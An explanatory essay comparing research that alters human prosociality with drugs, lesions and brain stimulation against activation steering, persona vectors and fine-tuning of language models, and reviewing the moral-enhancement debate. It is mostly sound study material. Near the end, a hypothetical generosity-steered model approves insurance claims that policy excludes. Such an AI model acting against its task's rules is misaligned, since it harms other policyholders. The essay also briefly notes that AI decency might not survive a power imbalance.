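# What drugs, brain lesions and brain stimulation that alter human prosociality suggest about editing AI values

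## How prosociality is measured and altered in people and in language models

Prosocial behaviour, such as giving, trusting, cooperating or helping, benefits others and often requires some personal sacrifice. For about two decades researchers have tried to make people more or less prosocial by giving them drugs such as oxytocin and MDMA or by stimulating their brains through the skull. They have also studied patients whose brain damage changed how they treat other people. More recently, researchers have begun similar experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They change the numbers a model computes internally and check whether its answers become more generous or more selfish.

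Increased generosity is hard to interpret in both people and language models. A person who gives away more money after taking a drug may care more about the recipient, expect something back, or feel cheerful. Similarly, when an edited model gives more away, a developer can't tell from that alone whether the edit improved its values. Few published works directly compare the human and AI research, so most parallels between them are inferences rather than findings.

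### Behaviour, feeling and understanding

Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, count both cooperation and one-way help, such as a donation to charity, as prosocial. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychology has broadly defined prosocial behaviour as action intended to benefit others, whereas behavioural economists tend to go by the choices people make when money is at stake. The economists' approach is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require deciding whether the model intends anything.

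Empathy is a separate matter and has at least two parts. Emotional (or affective) empathy means feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Cognitive empathy means correctly recognising what another person feels or thinks. A good swindler may have plenty of cognitive empathy but very little emotional empathy. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* (Depow and Inzlicht, 2025) also includes compassion, a feeling of warmth or concern for the other person. It distinguishes all three from personal distress, a self-focused unease at someone else's suffering. Distress can lead a person to leave the room instead of helping.

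A common laboratory measure is the Multifaceted Empathy Test. *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression* describes how participants view 40 photographs of people, half showing emotions such as sadness or anger and half showing joy or calm. Each photograph appears three times, each time with a different question. Participants choose the person's emotion from four options, which measures cognitive empathy. They also rate, on nine-point scales, how strongly they feel for the person and how aroused the picture makes them, and researchers treat both ratings as measures of emotional empathy. *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy* (Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues, 2025) considers this test together with a facial emotion recognition task, whose pictures range in steps of 10% from a neutral face to a fully happy, sad, angry or frightened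 one. Unlike answers about which emotion a person is showing, ratings of one's own feelings can't be checked against a right answer, and a drug might change how people use the scale as well as what they feel.

### States, dispositions and values

A state is a passing condition, a disposition is a lasting tendency to act in some way, and a value is what an agent treats as worth pursuing for its own sake. Three people might each give a coin to a beggar for different reasons. Anna gives because of a state. She is in a good mood because the sun is out, and she will walk past the same beggar tomorrow in the rain. Ben gives because of a disposition. He gives most weeks, whatever the weather, because his friends admire it. Only Carla gives because she values the beggar's welfare, and she would look for another way to help if she learned that coins were harming him. Someone who saw only these three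 gifts could not tell which came from a state, a disposition or a value.

Psychologists usually call dispositions traits. Depow and Inzlicht follow a theory that defines a trait as a pattern in a person's states across many situations. An extravert, for example, is outgoing more often than an introvert when the occasion arises. On this view, a single observation reveals little about a trait. Values are more abstract. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* adopts the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which values are desirable goals that people use as standards for judging actions, people and events, whether at work, at home or among strangers.

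An experiment run during the few hours a drug acts can therefore show at most a change of state. To show a changed disposition, researchers would have to observe the same people in several situations after the drug had worn off. Evidence about values is even harder to get, because a person could give the same gift out of habit, fear of disapproval or real concern.

### Economic games

Researchers often measure prosociality with economic games, because anyone can claim to be kind on a questionnaire. These games are short exchanges with fixed rules, usually anonymous and often played for real money.

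In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum, such as £10, with a recipient who has no say. A player who cared only about money would keep all of it. Because the recipient can't reward or punish the giver, Everett and colleagues treat the gift mainly as evidence of preferences (how much the giver wants each outcome) and hardly at all as evidence of beliefs (what the giver expects the other player to do). Some experimenters instead offer a choice between two fixed splits. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) did this in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* to vary whether the chooser ended up richer or poorer than the partner.

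The trust game adds a second move. An investor sends some money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies the amount, often by three, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the investor starts with £10 and sends £6, the receiver gets £18. If the receiver then returns £9, the investor finishes with £13 and the receiver with £9. If the receiver keeps everything, the investor finishes with £4. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. The amount sent is ambiguous, though, because a generous investor may send money as a gift, while a selfish one may send the same sum expecting a good return.

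In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split, as in the dictator game, but the responder can refuse it, and then both get nothing. A high offer may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of refusal. Researchers also record the lowest offer a responder would accept. A responder who turns down £2 out of £10 gives up £2 to deny the proposer £8, and Binder and colleagues treat such refusals as costly punishment of unfairness. It is therefore unclear whether a more prosocial person should refuse more or less often.

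In a public goods game, several players choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Borissova, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, asked participants how much of £5 they would contribute, with the total to be doubled and divided among everyone in the study, whether or not they contributed. With four players, a player gets back only 50p of each pound they contribute. If all four contribute their £5, each ends with £10. If one contributes nothing, that player ends with £12.50 and the other three with £7.50 each. Contributions measure cooperation, but they too depend on what a player expects the others to contribute.

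The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two options. Suppose each player earns £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns £5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Someone may cooperate because they want to help the other player or, as Everett and colleagues point out, because they expect the other player to cooperate too.

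The distinction between preferences and beliefs matters for every experiment that uses these games. If a drug raised the sums that investors sent in a trust game but left dictator gifts alone, it probably changed expectations rather than generosity. Task names can also be misleading. In the trust task that Borissova and colleagues used, no receiver made a decision. Participants looked at the faces of 20 supposed entrepreneurs and chose how much of a notional £500 to invest in each.

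Games are also limited because the same person may play differently on another day. Binder and colleagues cite correlations between first and repeat scores of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks, and 0.36 over about four months. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. They conclude that games work well for comparing groups and situations in large studies but poorly for diagnosing individuals. Questionnaires have weaknesses too, mainly that people like to present themselves as kind.

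Researchers now give language models the same games as written prompts, though a model has no money to lose. One way to measure a model's gift is to ask it for an amount. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, instead took the ten most probable next words in the model's reply, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. For example, if a model gave "50" a probability of 60% and "0" a probability of 20%, and the other eight words were not amounts, the two probabilities would be rescaled to 75% and 25%, and the measured gift would be 37.5.

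### Placebos, blinding and preregistration

People who expect a drug to make them more loving may act more lovingly even if the drug has no effect. Researchers therefore give some participants a placebo, an inactive substitute that looks the same, and compare them with those who took the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know who received which, so their expectations should affect both groups equally.

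The trial by Borissova and colleagues used a typical design. Twenty-five people took 100 mg of MDMA at one session and 100 mg of vitamin C at another, a week apart, with the order balanced across participants. Each person was compared with themselves, so stable differences between people could not be mistaken for effects of the drug. The tasks began two hours after participants took the capsule. Blinding is difficult with MDMA because people who have taken it before may well recognise the feeling.

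The placebo for brain stimulation is called sham stimulation. Weak currents make the scalp tingle or itch, so the sham has to imitate this feeling. *Sham tDCS controls* (Ljubisavljevic, Basha and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional method, in which the device raises the current for about 30 seconds and then lowers it to zero or nearly zero. The paper advises asking participants during the session whether they think the current is on, because a single guess at the end can make the blinding look better than it was. Some teams add an active control, which is real stimulation that should not affect the behaviour being studied.

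Preregistration guards against a different problem, which is that a researcher who measures many things can usually find something that changed. If a drug does nothing and a team runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that preregisters its study records its hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, so readers can tell which findings were predicted and which were noticed afterwards. Statistical corrections also help. Borissova and colleagues had 11 scales for mood and symptoms, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 11 and required a p-value below 0.0045.

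### What drugs, damage and stimulation do to a brain

Oxytocin is a hormone that also carries signals within the brain and plays a part in social bonding and attachment. Participants take it as a nasal spray, in the hope that enough reaches the brain. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (Niazi, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that oxytocin makes social cues seem more important, which would not necessarily make people kinder.

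MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, is chemically related to amphetamine. It acts mainly by making nerve cells release large amounts of serotonin, a chemical messenger, and it also affects dopamine and norepinephrine.

Lesion studies compare patients who already have damage in a particular brain region, for example from a stroke or a tumour, with healthy people or with patients whose damage lies elsewhere. One region that recurs in this research is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes and has a role in valuing options. If patients with damage there behave differently, the region probably contributes to the behaviour. Researchers do not choose where the damage falls, and according to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, they cannot separate the functions of two regions that are always damaged together.

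In transcranial magnetic stimulation, an experimenter holds a coil against the head and sends out brief magnetic pulses that induce currents strong enough to make nerve cells fire. The pulses usually reach 1.5 to 3 cm beneath the scalp, according to *Noninvasive Brain Stimulation Techniques and Their Efficacy in Treating Cognition and Memory* (Valverde, Clark and colleagues, 2026). Trains of one pulse per second or fewer tend to make the tissue less excitable, and trains of more than five per second tend to make it more excitable. The pulses also interfere with whatever the tissue is doing, so psychologists use them to produce what Rothwell (2018), in *Transcranial brain stimulation*, calls a short-lasting "virtual lesion".

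Transcranial electrical stimulation, a gentler method, passes a current of one or two milliamps through electrodes on the scalp. Perhaps 10 to 25% of the current reaches the brain's surface. That is too little to make cells fire, but it changes how readily they fire in response to other signals. Direct current is supposed to raise or lower activity under an electrode, depending on the electrode's polarity, and alternating current is supposed to pull the cells' firing rhythm towards its own frequency.

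### Steering and other ways to change a model

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms them in a series of steps called layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download. Each of its 32 layers computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of the text. The activations differ from one prompt to the next. The model also has roughly eight billion weights, which are the numbers that determine how the activations at one layer produce those at the next. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

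Activation steering means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v

Here h stands for the original activations at some layer, v for the steering vector, a for the steering strength and h' for the result. To obtain v, researchers often run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that bring out its opposite, average the activations for each set, and take the difference between the averages.

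Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on generous prompts and (1, 2) on selfish prompts. The steering vector is then v = (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). If a neutral prompt produces (2, 2), a researcher using a strength of 0.5 adds half of v, which is (1, −0.5), and the model continues from (3, 1.5). A strength of −0.5 would instead give (1, 2.5), a move in the selfish direction.

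The same vector can also be used to measure activations. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results gives a score called a projection. The generous average scores 3×2 + 1×(−1) = 5 and the selfish average scores 0. The neutral prompt scores 2 before steering and 4.5 after it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses projections to track how altruistic a model's internal activity looks.

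The averages come from many examples. Sun and Zhang had one AI model write 50 moral dilemmas, and put each of them to the model under study with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. A third model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang used a pair of answers for the vector only if the one given under the encouraging instruction scored at least 50 and the other scored less than 50. Zhang and colleagues used a narrower contrast, between prompts that differed only in whether they called the decision maker "generous" or "selfish".

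Steering strengths from different papers are not comparable, because each team scales its vectors differently. In Sun and Zhang's work, a strength of 1 adds the whole average difference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scales every vector to a length of 1, then multiplies it by a factor that adjusts for the layer. It also looks for the range of strengths in which the model still writes normal text, since too large an addition produces gibberish.

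A single activation rarely represents just one concept, because many concepts overlap in the same numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Zhang and colleagues started with more than eight million features across the 32 layers. They scored each feature by how far the difference in activations between the generous and selfish prompts lay along its direction, and discarded any whose score did not keep the same sign across nine differently worded pairs of prompts. They kept the 2,048 features with the highest average scores, and later built their steering vector from some of these.

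A feature that is active when a model gives generously may have no influence on how much it gives. Activation patching can test for this influence. The researcher records the activations under one prompt and copies some of them into a run under another, without changing the text or the weights. In the two-number model, replacing the first number of a selfish run at (1, 2) with the value from a generous run produces (3, 2). If the model then gives more, that number has a causal effect. Patching needs a matching pair of runs, whereas a steering vector, once made, works on prompts that have no counterpart.

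Ablation means removing a feature or component from the computation to see what changes. To ablate the generous direction in the two-number model, the researcher subtracts however much of v is present. For the neutral prompt at (2, 2), subtracting 0.4v leaves (1.2, 2.4), whose projection onto v is zero. The amount subtracted varies with the prompt, whereas steering at a fixed strength adds the same amount to every prompt. As in a lesion study, if the behaviour survives the loss of a component, it did not depend on that component alone.

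Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer continues training the model on chosen examples, such as conversations in which the assistant shares fairly, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to make similar answers more probable. The change persists in every later conversation, whereas a steered model returns to its usual computation as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector. Representation editing is a broader term for any direct change to how a model represents something, whether a temporary change to the activations or a lasting change to the weights.

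All of these methods can have side effects, meaning changes in behaviours other than the targeted one. Researchers find only the side effects they test for, so Ong and colleagues steer one behaviour at a time and have a separate model score every answer on 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal of harmful requests.

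## Three views of what the human studies teach

Writers have drawn three lessons from attempts to change how people treat each other. Some philosophers argue that biomedical treatment could improve people's moral dispositions directly, and that using it would sometimes be right. Critics see the same drugs and stimulators as a warning. A few AI researchers would rather find out what makes people care about each other and build a version of it into a machine. The third view was developed with AI in mind, but the first two are about human beings, so applying them to language models is an inference.

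### Changing dispositions directly

Critics of enhancement often object that it would benefit the people who receive it at everyone else's expense. For example, a student who took a drug to become cleverer might beat others to a job. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, proposes better motives as a kind of enhancement that escapes this objection. Douglas defines moral enhancement as changing oneself in a way that one could reasonably expect to lead to better future motives, taken together, than one would otherwise have had. A motive is any mental state or process that makes a person act unless another motive prevents it. A change that improved one motive but made the person's motives worse overall would not count. Douglas does not claim that the enhanced person will necessarily act better.

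Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, with some putting correct reasoning first and others sympathy. Douglas avoids the dispute by proposing to weaken certain emotions instead of strengthening any. These "counter-moral emotions" either interfere with every plausible good motive or are plainly bad motives. Douglas's two examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Someone with a racial aversion may weigh people's claims unfairly and feel less sympathy for them, so weakening the aversion should help whether morality rests on reasoning or feeling. Douglas cautions, however, that a bystander to a street attack may need sudden aggression, and that more sympathy would not improve someone already overwhelmed by it.

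Douglas then imagines a man called Smith, who can take a pill that weakens such an emotion. Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons, and the pill's only effects are better motives and whatever follows from them. Under these conditions Douglas finds no good reason for Smith to refuse. He answers the worry that Smith would lose the freedom to act badly by arguing that the pill quiets mechanisms that interfere with Smith's reasoning, and so leaves him freer to act on his good motives. The argument is careful, but it shows only that a pill with no side effects would probably be permissible. Experiments would have to establish whether any real drug resembles that pill.

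Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, make a more urgent case, arguing that harming is much easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Technology widens the gap, because a small group with a nuclear or biological weapon might end all worthwhile life on Earth, whereas nobody can guarantee that such life will continue. Human moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups with simple tools. They doubt that education alone can improve it quickly enough, so they also want research into genetic and other biological means of moral improvement.

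They identify altruism and a sense of justice as the core moral dispositions. They argue that both have a biological basis, partly on the evidence that identical twins resemble each other in these traits, and so biomedical treatment should in principle be able to affect them. Altruism, as they define it, includes both empathy, the ability to vividly imagine another person's experience, and a concern that the other person feel good and not suffer. A drug that improved only empathy would therefore improve only part of altruism.

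Their main opponent, the philosopher John Harris, thinks that better reasoning would be enough. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right and fail to do it, so more knowledge wouldn't help them. Harris also fears that moral enhancement would reduce freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that it wouldn't, whether or not freedom is compatible with determinism. If people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, then a treatment that more often causes them to do what they think good takes no freedom away. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment could fully determine those choices either. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they add that effective enhancement would depend on moral reasoning and could not replace it.

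They concede that the techniques are not imminent and may come too late. Their argument from urgency is a reason to look for a treatment, but not evidence that one exists.

Some defenders of enhancement have since moved away from the idea of increasing one good trait. In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017) contrast two meanings of enhancement. It can mean making a capacity, such as empathy, do more of what it normally does, or it can mean making the person a morally better agent, which is the meaning they prefer. More empathy does not always make someone a better agent. Counsellors who cannot distance themselves from their clients' pain may burn out, and people give more readily to save one sick child they can picture than to stop hospitals declining, even if the decline would cause preventable deaths. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu conclude that a better target would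 be the ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and to feel it or hold it back accordingly.

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu propose drugs as an aid to moral learning, under three conditions. The drug should accompany established forms of moral education, it should leave people able to reflect critically on any insight they have while taking it, and it should be thoroughly studied and taken with valid consent. Critics had said that a reader of Tolstoy learns reasons to be less judgmental, whereas a person who swallows a pill only has different feelings. Earp and his colleagues reply by asking about someone who reads Tolstoy while taking the pill. They compare this with the ceremonial use of ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic plant brew, in parts of the Amazon basin, where a shaman teaches the initiate and the drug is supposed to make the teaching sink in. They do not recommend any current drug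 and say they are not prepared to argue that any meets all three conditions.

Earp (2018) develops the idea for drugs such as psilocybin in *Psychedelic Moral Enhancement*. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025) extend it to virtual reality and to an AI system that asks its user Socratic questions in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*. In each case, the technology helps a person improve without determining the result. Gordon and colleagues add that it is an open question whether these technologies work roughly as advertised.

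Training already changes a model's dispositions, so AI developers seldom ask whether they may change them and focus on how precisely they can. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues drew on ideas from cognitive neuroscience to describe an approach they called representation engineering. They looked for directions in a model's activations that corresponded to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. They used these directions to read what the model was representing, then shifted the activations along them to change its answers.

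In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied this approach to character. Their method starts from a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, generates prompts that encourage and discourage it, and uses them to build a steering vector, which they called a persona vector. Developers can use the vector to detect when a model is drifting towards the trait and to flag training examples likely to push the model that way. They can also subtract the vector while the model runs, but Chen and colleagues found that this could lower the model's general ability. The team preserved more of that ability by adding the vector for a bad trait during training, so that the training data no longer pushed the weights in that direction, and removing it afterwards.

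Subtracting a vector for malice is a little like weakening one of Douglas's counter-moral emotions. Adding a vector only during training is a little like taking a drug only during moral education, except that Chen and colleagues added the unwanted trait, while Earp would add a helpful state of mind. Both parallels are inferences. Douglas and Earp were defending people who choose to change themselves, whereas a developer who edits a model makes that choice for it.

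### The human record as a warning

Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher, and Eric Racine, a neuroethicist, reviewed seven treatments that others had proposed as moral enhancers. According to Medical Xpress's *'Moral enhancement' technologies are neither feasible nor wise, study says* (2017), they found that many had some effect but each had a serious fault. Two of the brain stimulation methods appeared to make people more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge an act by the total good it does.

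| Treatment | Effect that others reported or hoped for | Fault that Dubljević and Racine found |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin | More trust | Trust rises only within one's own group, and cooperation with outsiders can fall |
| SSRIs (a common type of antidepressant) | Less aggression | Serious side effects, including a higher risk of suicide |
| Amphetamines | More motivation to act | Motivation rises for every kind of behaviour, and the drugs are addictive |
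| Beta blockers (heart drugs) | Weaker implicit racist responses | They blunt all emotional responses |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | Different answers to moral dilemmas | More utilitarian choices may not be more moral |
| Transcranial direct current stimulation | More utilitarian choices | More utilitarian choices may not be more moral |
| Deep brain stimulation (implanted electrodes) | More motivation | No evidence of any effect on moral behaviour |

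Most of these faults concern crude tools. In the Scientific American essay *"Moral Enhancement" Is Science Fiction, not Science Fact*, Dubljević compares the treatments to tuning clockwork with a hammer. Better tools might answer that complaint, but the essay also raises a problem that even a perfect tool would not remove. On Dubljević's theory, people reach a moral judgement by quickly weighing three things: the person who acts, the act, and its consequences. Strengthening any one of them can upset the balance. Someone who gave too much weight to acts might refuse to lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is, while someone who gave too much weight to consequences might approve of killing a healthy passer-by to supply organs to five patients.

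Others reach a similar conclusion from what is known about the brain. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu themselves quote John Shook, who wrote that no unified system produces moral judgements and that different kinds of judgement draw on different processes. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett points out that serotonin affects learning, appetite, sleep, pain and memory as well as social behaviour, and acts on at least 17 types of receptor. A drug that changes serotonin throughout the brain is therefore likely to change much besides social behaviour. Future drugs might act on only one type of receptor in one region, but Crockett notes that, if some philosophers are right, such precise control would threaten freedom more.

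The critics disagree about what a morally defective person lacks. Dubljević thinks that consequences dominate psychopaths' judgement. Crockett reads the research as showing that psychopaths can tell right from wrong but that their motivation is at fault. The disagreement affects treatment, because a doctor who agreed with Dubljević would try to restore a balance between judgements, while one who agreed with Crockett would try to strengthen a motive.

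Even a reliable increase in kindness might not be a moral improvement. Earp quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of a judge who feels so much for a defendant that she acquits him despite overwhelming evidence of guilt. In another of Sparrow's examples, a parent neglects a child out of an excessive concern for justice towards strangers. Both have more of a trait that people usually praise. Crockett (2014), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Decision Making*, imagines a precise drug that makes people strongly averse to harming others, and asks whether it should go only to violent criminals or into the water supply. Neuroscience can't settle that, because it is a question about what people ought to do.

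A person who behaves better may not have better values. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports that several authors doubt that changing behaviour is enough if a person's moral reasoning, insight and will stay the same. Ben, who gives to the beggar because his friends admire it, might give twice as often after treatment and still not care about the beggar the way Carla does.

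The effect of a good motive also depends on who else is involved. In Douglas's example, two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catch. Neither can see what the other catches, but each knows the other's motives, and Jim cares only about his own payoff. If Jack's motives are bad, so that he is bound to overfish, Jim gets 5 by keeping to the limit and 1 by breaking it, so he keeps to it. If Jack's motives are good, so that he is bound to keep to the limit, Jim gets 10 by doing the same and 11 by cheating, so he cheats. Jack's better motives therefore make Jim behave worse. Douglas then changes Jim's payoffs slightly. With a bad partner, Jim now gets 1 by keeping to the limit and 5 by breaking it, and with a good partner he gets 10 by keeping to it and 9 by breaking it, so Jack's better motives make him behave better. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement is unlikely to increase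 cheating overall. But the example also shows that nobody could predict the result from Jack's motives alone.

Defenders of enhancement have answered several of these criticisms. Douglas, in a passage that Earp quotes, points out that most medical treatments are blunt and sometimes do harm, and that doctors respond by using them cautiously and making them more precise rather than giving up medicine. The comparison works best when a patient has something clearly wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose argument Earp, Douglas and Savulescu discuss, thinks treatment might safely correct an isolated defect, such as a psychopath's lack of empathy. But he expects attempts to raise an ordinary person above the normal range to go wrong, because they would require adjusting several dispositions at once and keeping them in balance.

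*Normal Human Variation* offers a cleverer reply. Harris and a colleague, Sarah Chan, had objected that citalopram, an SSRI, gives emotion more influence over moral decisions. If it does, and if that influence is bad, then there is a case for lowering serotonin, and the objection supports biomedical intervention in the opposite direction. This is a good answer to someone who rejects all such interventions, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know which direction is an improvement. Dubljević's worry about balance is that for many judgements there may be no such direction.

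Earp, Douglas and Savulescu answer the objection about moral disagreement by saying that people can agree about the extremes, and that even a small move away from the worst conduct would be an improvement. They also accept that many useful interventions would have to be complex and subtle, and that attempts might make people morally worse. Douglas argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011) that Harris's objections show only that changing emotions directly is sometimes impermissible, but he allows that the risk of moral decline might become a more troubling objection. By this stage the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since neither expects a pill that simply makes people good.

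These critics were not assessing activation steering. Their complaint about blunt tools applies less to steering, because a researcher can choose the layer at which to add a vector, set its strength exactly and stop adding it at any moment, which a doctor cannot do with a drug. Their complaint about balance applies whatever the tool. If a company steers a model towards generosity and has it assess insurance claims, the model may approve claims that the policy excludes, at the expense of other policyholders. Like Sparrow's judge, it would be doing its job badly, even though it would score as more prosocial in a dictator game.

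### Copying the sources of concern

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks how people's concern for others arises, rather than how to increase or decrease it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by genes. It supplies innate rewards, so that pain feels bad and eating when hungry feels good.

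Byrnes uses the term "Steering Subsystem" for a part of the brain that supplies rewards. Its nearest counterpart in AI is the reward function in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries things, receives scores, and gradually does more of whatever scores well. The Steering Subsystem is unrelated to activation steering.

Byrnes's account has to explain how the two parts communicate. The learning part stores the information that a friend looks unhappy as unlabelled patterns, and the innate part has no concept of a friend. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, and it is central to a 2026 version of the paper. The proposed solution has several steps.

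1. Inborn detectors respond to simple cues, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. Other circuits learn which thoughts tend to accompany that signal. Later the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.
3. While the signal is on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be the one the observer attributes to the other person.
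4. The innate part already recognises pleasure and displeasure from the observer's own case. It now treats the other person's apparent feeling as a reason to issue a reward or a punishment.

Two other quantities affect the result. One records whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other how much is at stake. In simplified form:

reward = f × s × p

Here f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, s measures the stakes, and p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. If a friend is in distress (p = −3) and the stakes are fairly high (s = 2), the reward is −6, so the observer feels bad and wants the distress to stop. If an enemy is in the same distress, the reward is +6, and the observer enjoys it. Byrnes therefore calls the mechanism a "compassion / spite circuit". The same circuit is supposed to make people want to be liked, because it responds strongly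 to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the observer.

If Byrnes is right, a drug that strengthened the whole circuit would increase both compassion and spite, and only a change in f would turn one into the other. Byrnes does not make this prediction about drugs, but it follows from the model and is a reason to study the circuit before trying to amplify its output.

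*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives another reason to look at rewards. On this account, desires are learned, and the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. An evening of drug-induced warmth should therefore have little lasting influence unless it changes what the person later finds rewarding or which situations they seek out. This is also an inference from the theory.

The same essay describes how sympathy can go wrong. "Sympathy Reward" is Byrnes's name for the pleasure of seeing friends happy and the displeasure of seeing them suffer. The obvious way to escape the displeasure is to help, but a person can also look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or stop thinking of the sufferer as a person. Sympathy therefore gives people a motive to dehumanise others as well as to help them. People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as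 teddy bears, and it gives them some motive to slip a mood-lifting drug into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. Byrnes thinks that the wish for approval usually holds such impulses back. A machine built with only sympathy would lack that restraint.

Byrnes considers the division of the brain and the first two steps rock-solid, is fairly confident about the third, and describes the circuit itself, which begins with the fourth, as speculative and oversimplified at best. A reader of *Social drives 1* raised cases that seem not to fit, such as envying friends, admiring rivals, pitying wounded enemies and feeling guilty about things that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes answered that someone can seem a friend one second and an enemy the next, depending on what the observer notices about them, and that envy is a general kind of frustration rather than a social instinct. The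 reader found these answers plausible but complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as the conversation went on, and suggested experiments, such as recording tiny movements of the face. Byrnes doubted that they would settle much, because either result would be easy to explain. If the theory can accommodate either result, it does not yet have much experimental support, however well it fits everyday life.

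Cameron Berg, who also works on AI safety, has proposed a broader version of the plan. Many safety schemes keep a human in charge of important decisions. Berg argues that people trust a human in that role because most human brains run processes that produce concern for others. Few people would give the role to a psychopath. Under Berg's proposal, researchers would describe these prosocial processes mathematically, as neuroscientists have begun to do, and then build a refined version into an advanced AI that learns by reinforcement.

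An obvious objection is that people are also jealous, short-sighted and preoccupied with status. Berg suspects that having engineers copy altruism and leave out envy is too simple a solution, because the capacity to love a neighbour may bring with it the capacity to hate the neighbour's killer. Berg thinks the better answer is that people can recognise and criticise these faults in themselves, and that this ability may be the most important one to copy.

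Other researchers objected to Berg that people may treat each other decently because those around them are about as strong and can retaliate. Human treatment of farm animals suggests that such decency may not survive a large imbalance of power, and an advanced AI might be far stronger than the people it dealt with. Berg pointed to evidence that more intelligent people are no less prosocial, but human intelligence varies so little that this is weak evidence about a much more capable machine. Someone in the discussion suggested training artificial agents with very unequal computing power together to see whether their good behaviour survived. Critics also argued that decades of dealing with other people matter more than any inborn process. Berg replied that young children and even chimpanzees help others without such experience, though helping someone reach a dropped object takes far less judgement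 than a human overseer needs.

Byrnes and Berg's plans are for a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, and today's language models may not be brain-like enough for the plans to apply directly. Researchers have tried to apply ideas from human empathy to existing models. For example, self-other overlap training adjusts a model to represent itself and others more similarly.

### Where the views part

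Several disagreements among these writers turn on questions that experiments can address, at least in part.

- **Are the effects dependable?** A treatment is of no use to enhancers unless it works again in other laboratories and on other people. Critics need dependable effects as well. If oxytocin does not reliably increase trust, it may not reliably increase hostility to outsiders either.
- **Does conduct follow feeling?** Douglas's definition asks only for better motives, but Persson and Savulescu want fewer catastrophes, so for them better motives have to show up in what people do. Byrnes gives a reason for doubt, since someone who feels another's pain more sharply may try harder to avoid seeing it.
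- **Can anyone isolate concern for others?** Persson and Savulescu treat altruism as a disposition that treatment might reach. Shook thinks that moral judgement has no single system behind it, and Byrnes puts compassion and spite in the same circuit. Studies of brain damage bear on this, as do ablations in language models.
- **Can researchers change the weight that concern carries?** Someone may care about other people and still let self-interest win nearly every time. An enhancer would like to raise the weight of the concern without creating it from nothing. Dubljević would ask what then loses weight.
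- **What else changes?** Smith's pill has no side effects because Douglas says so. With a real drug or vector, researchers have to look for them, including kindness that goes only to the agent's own group.
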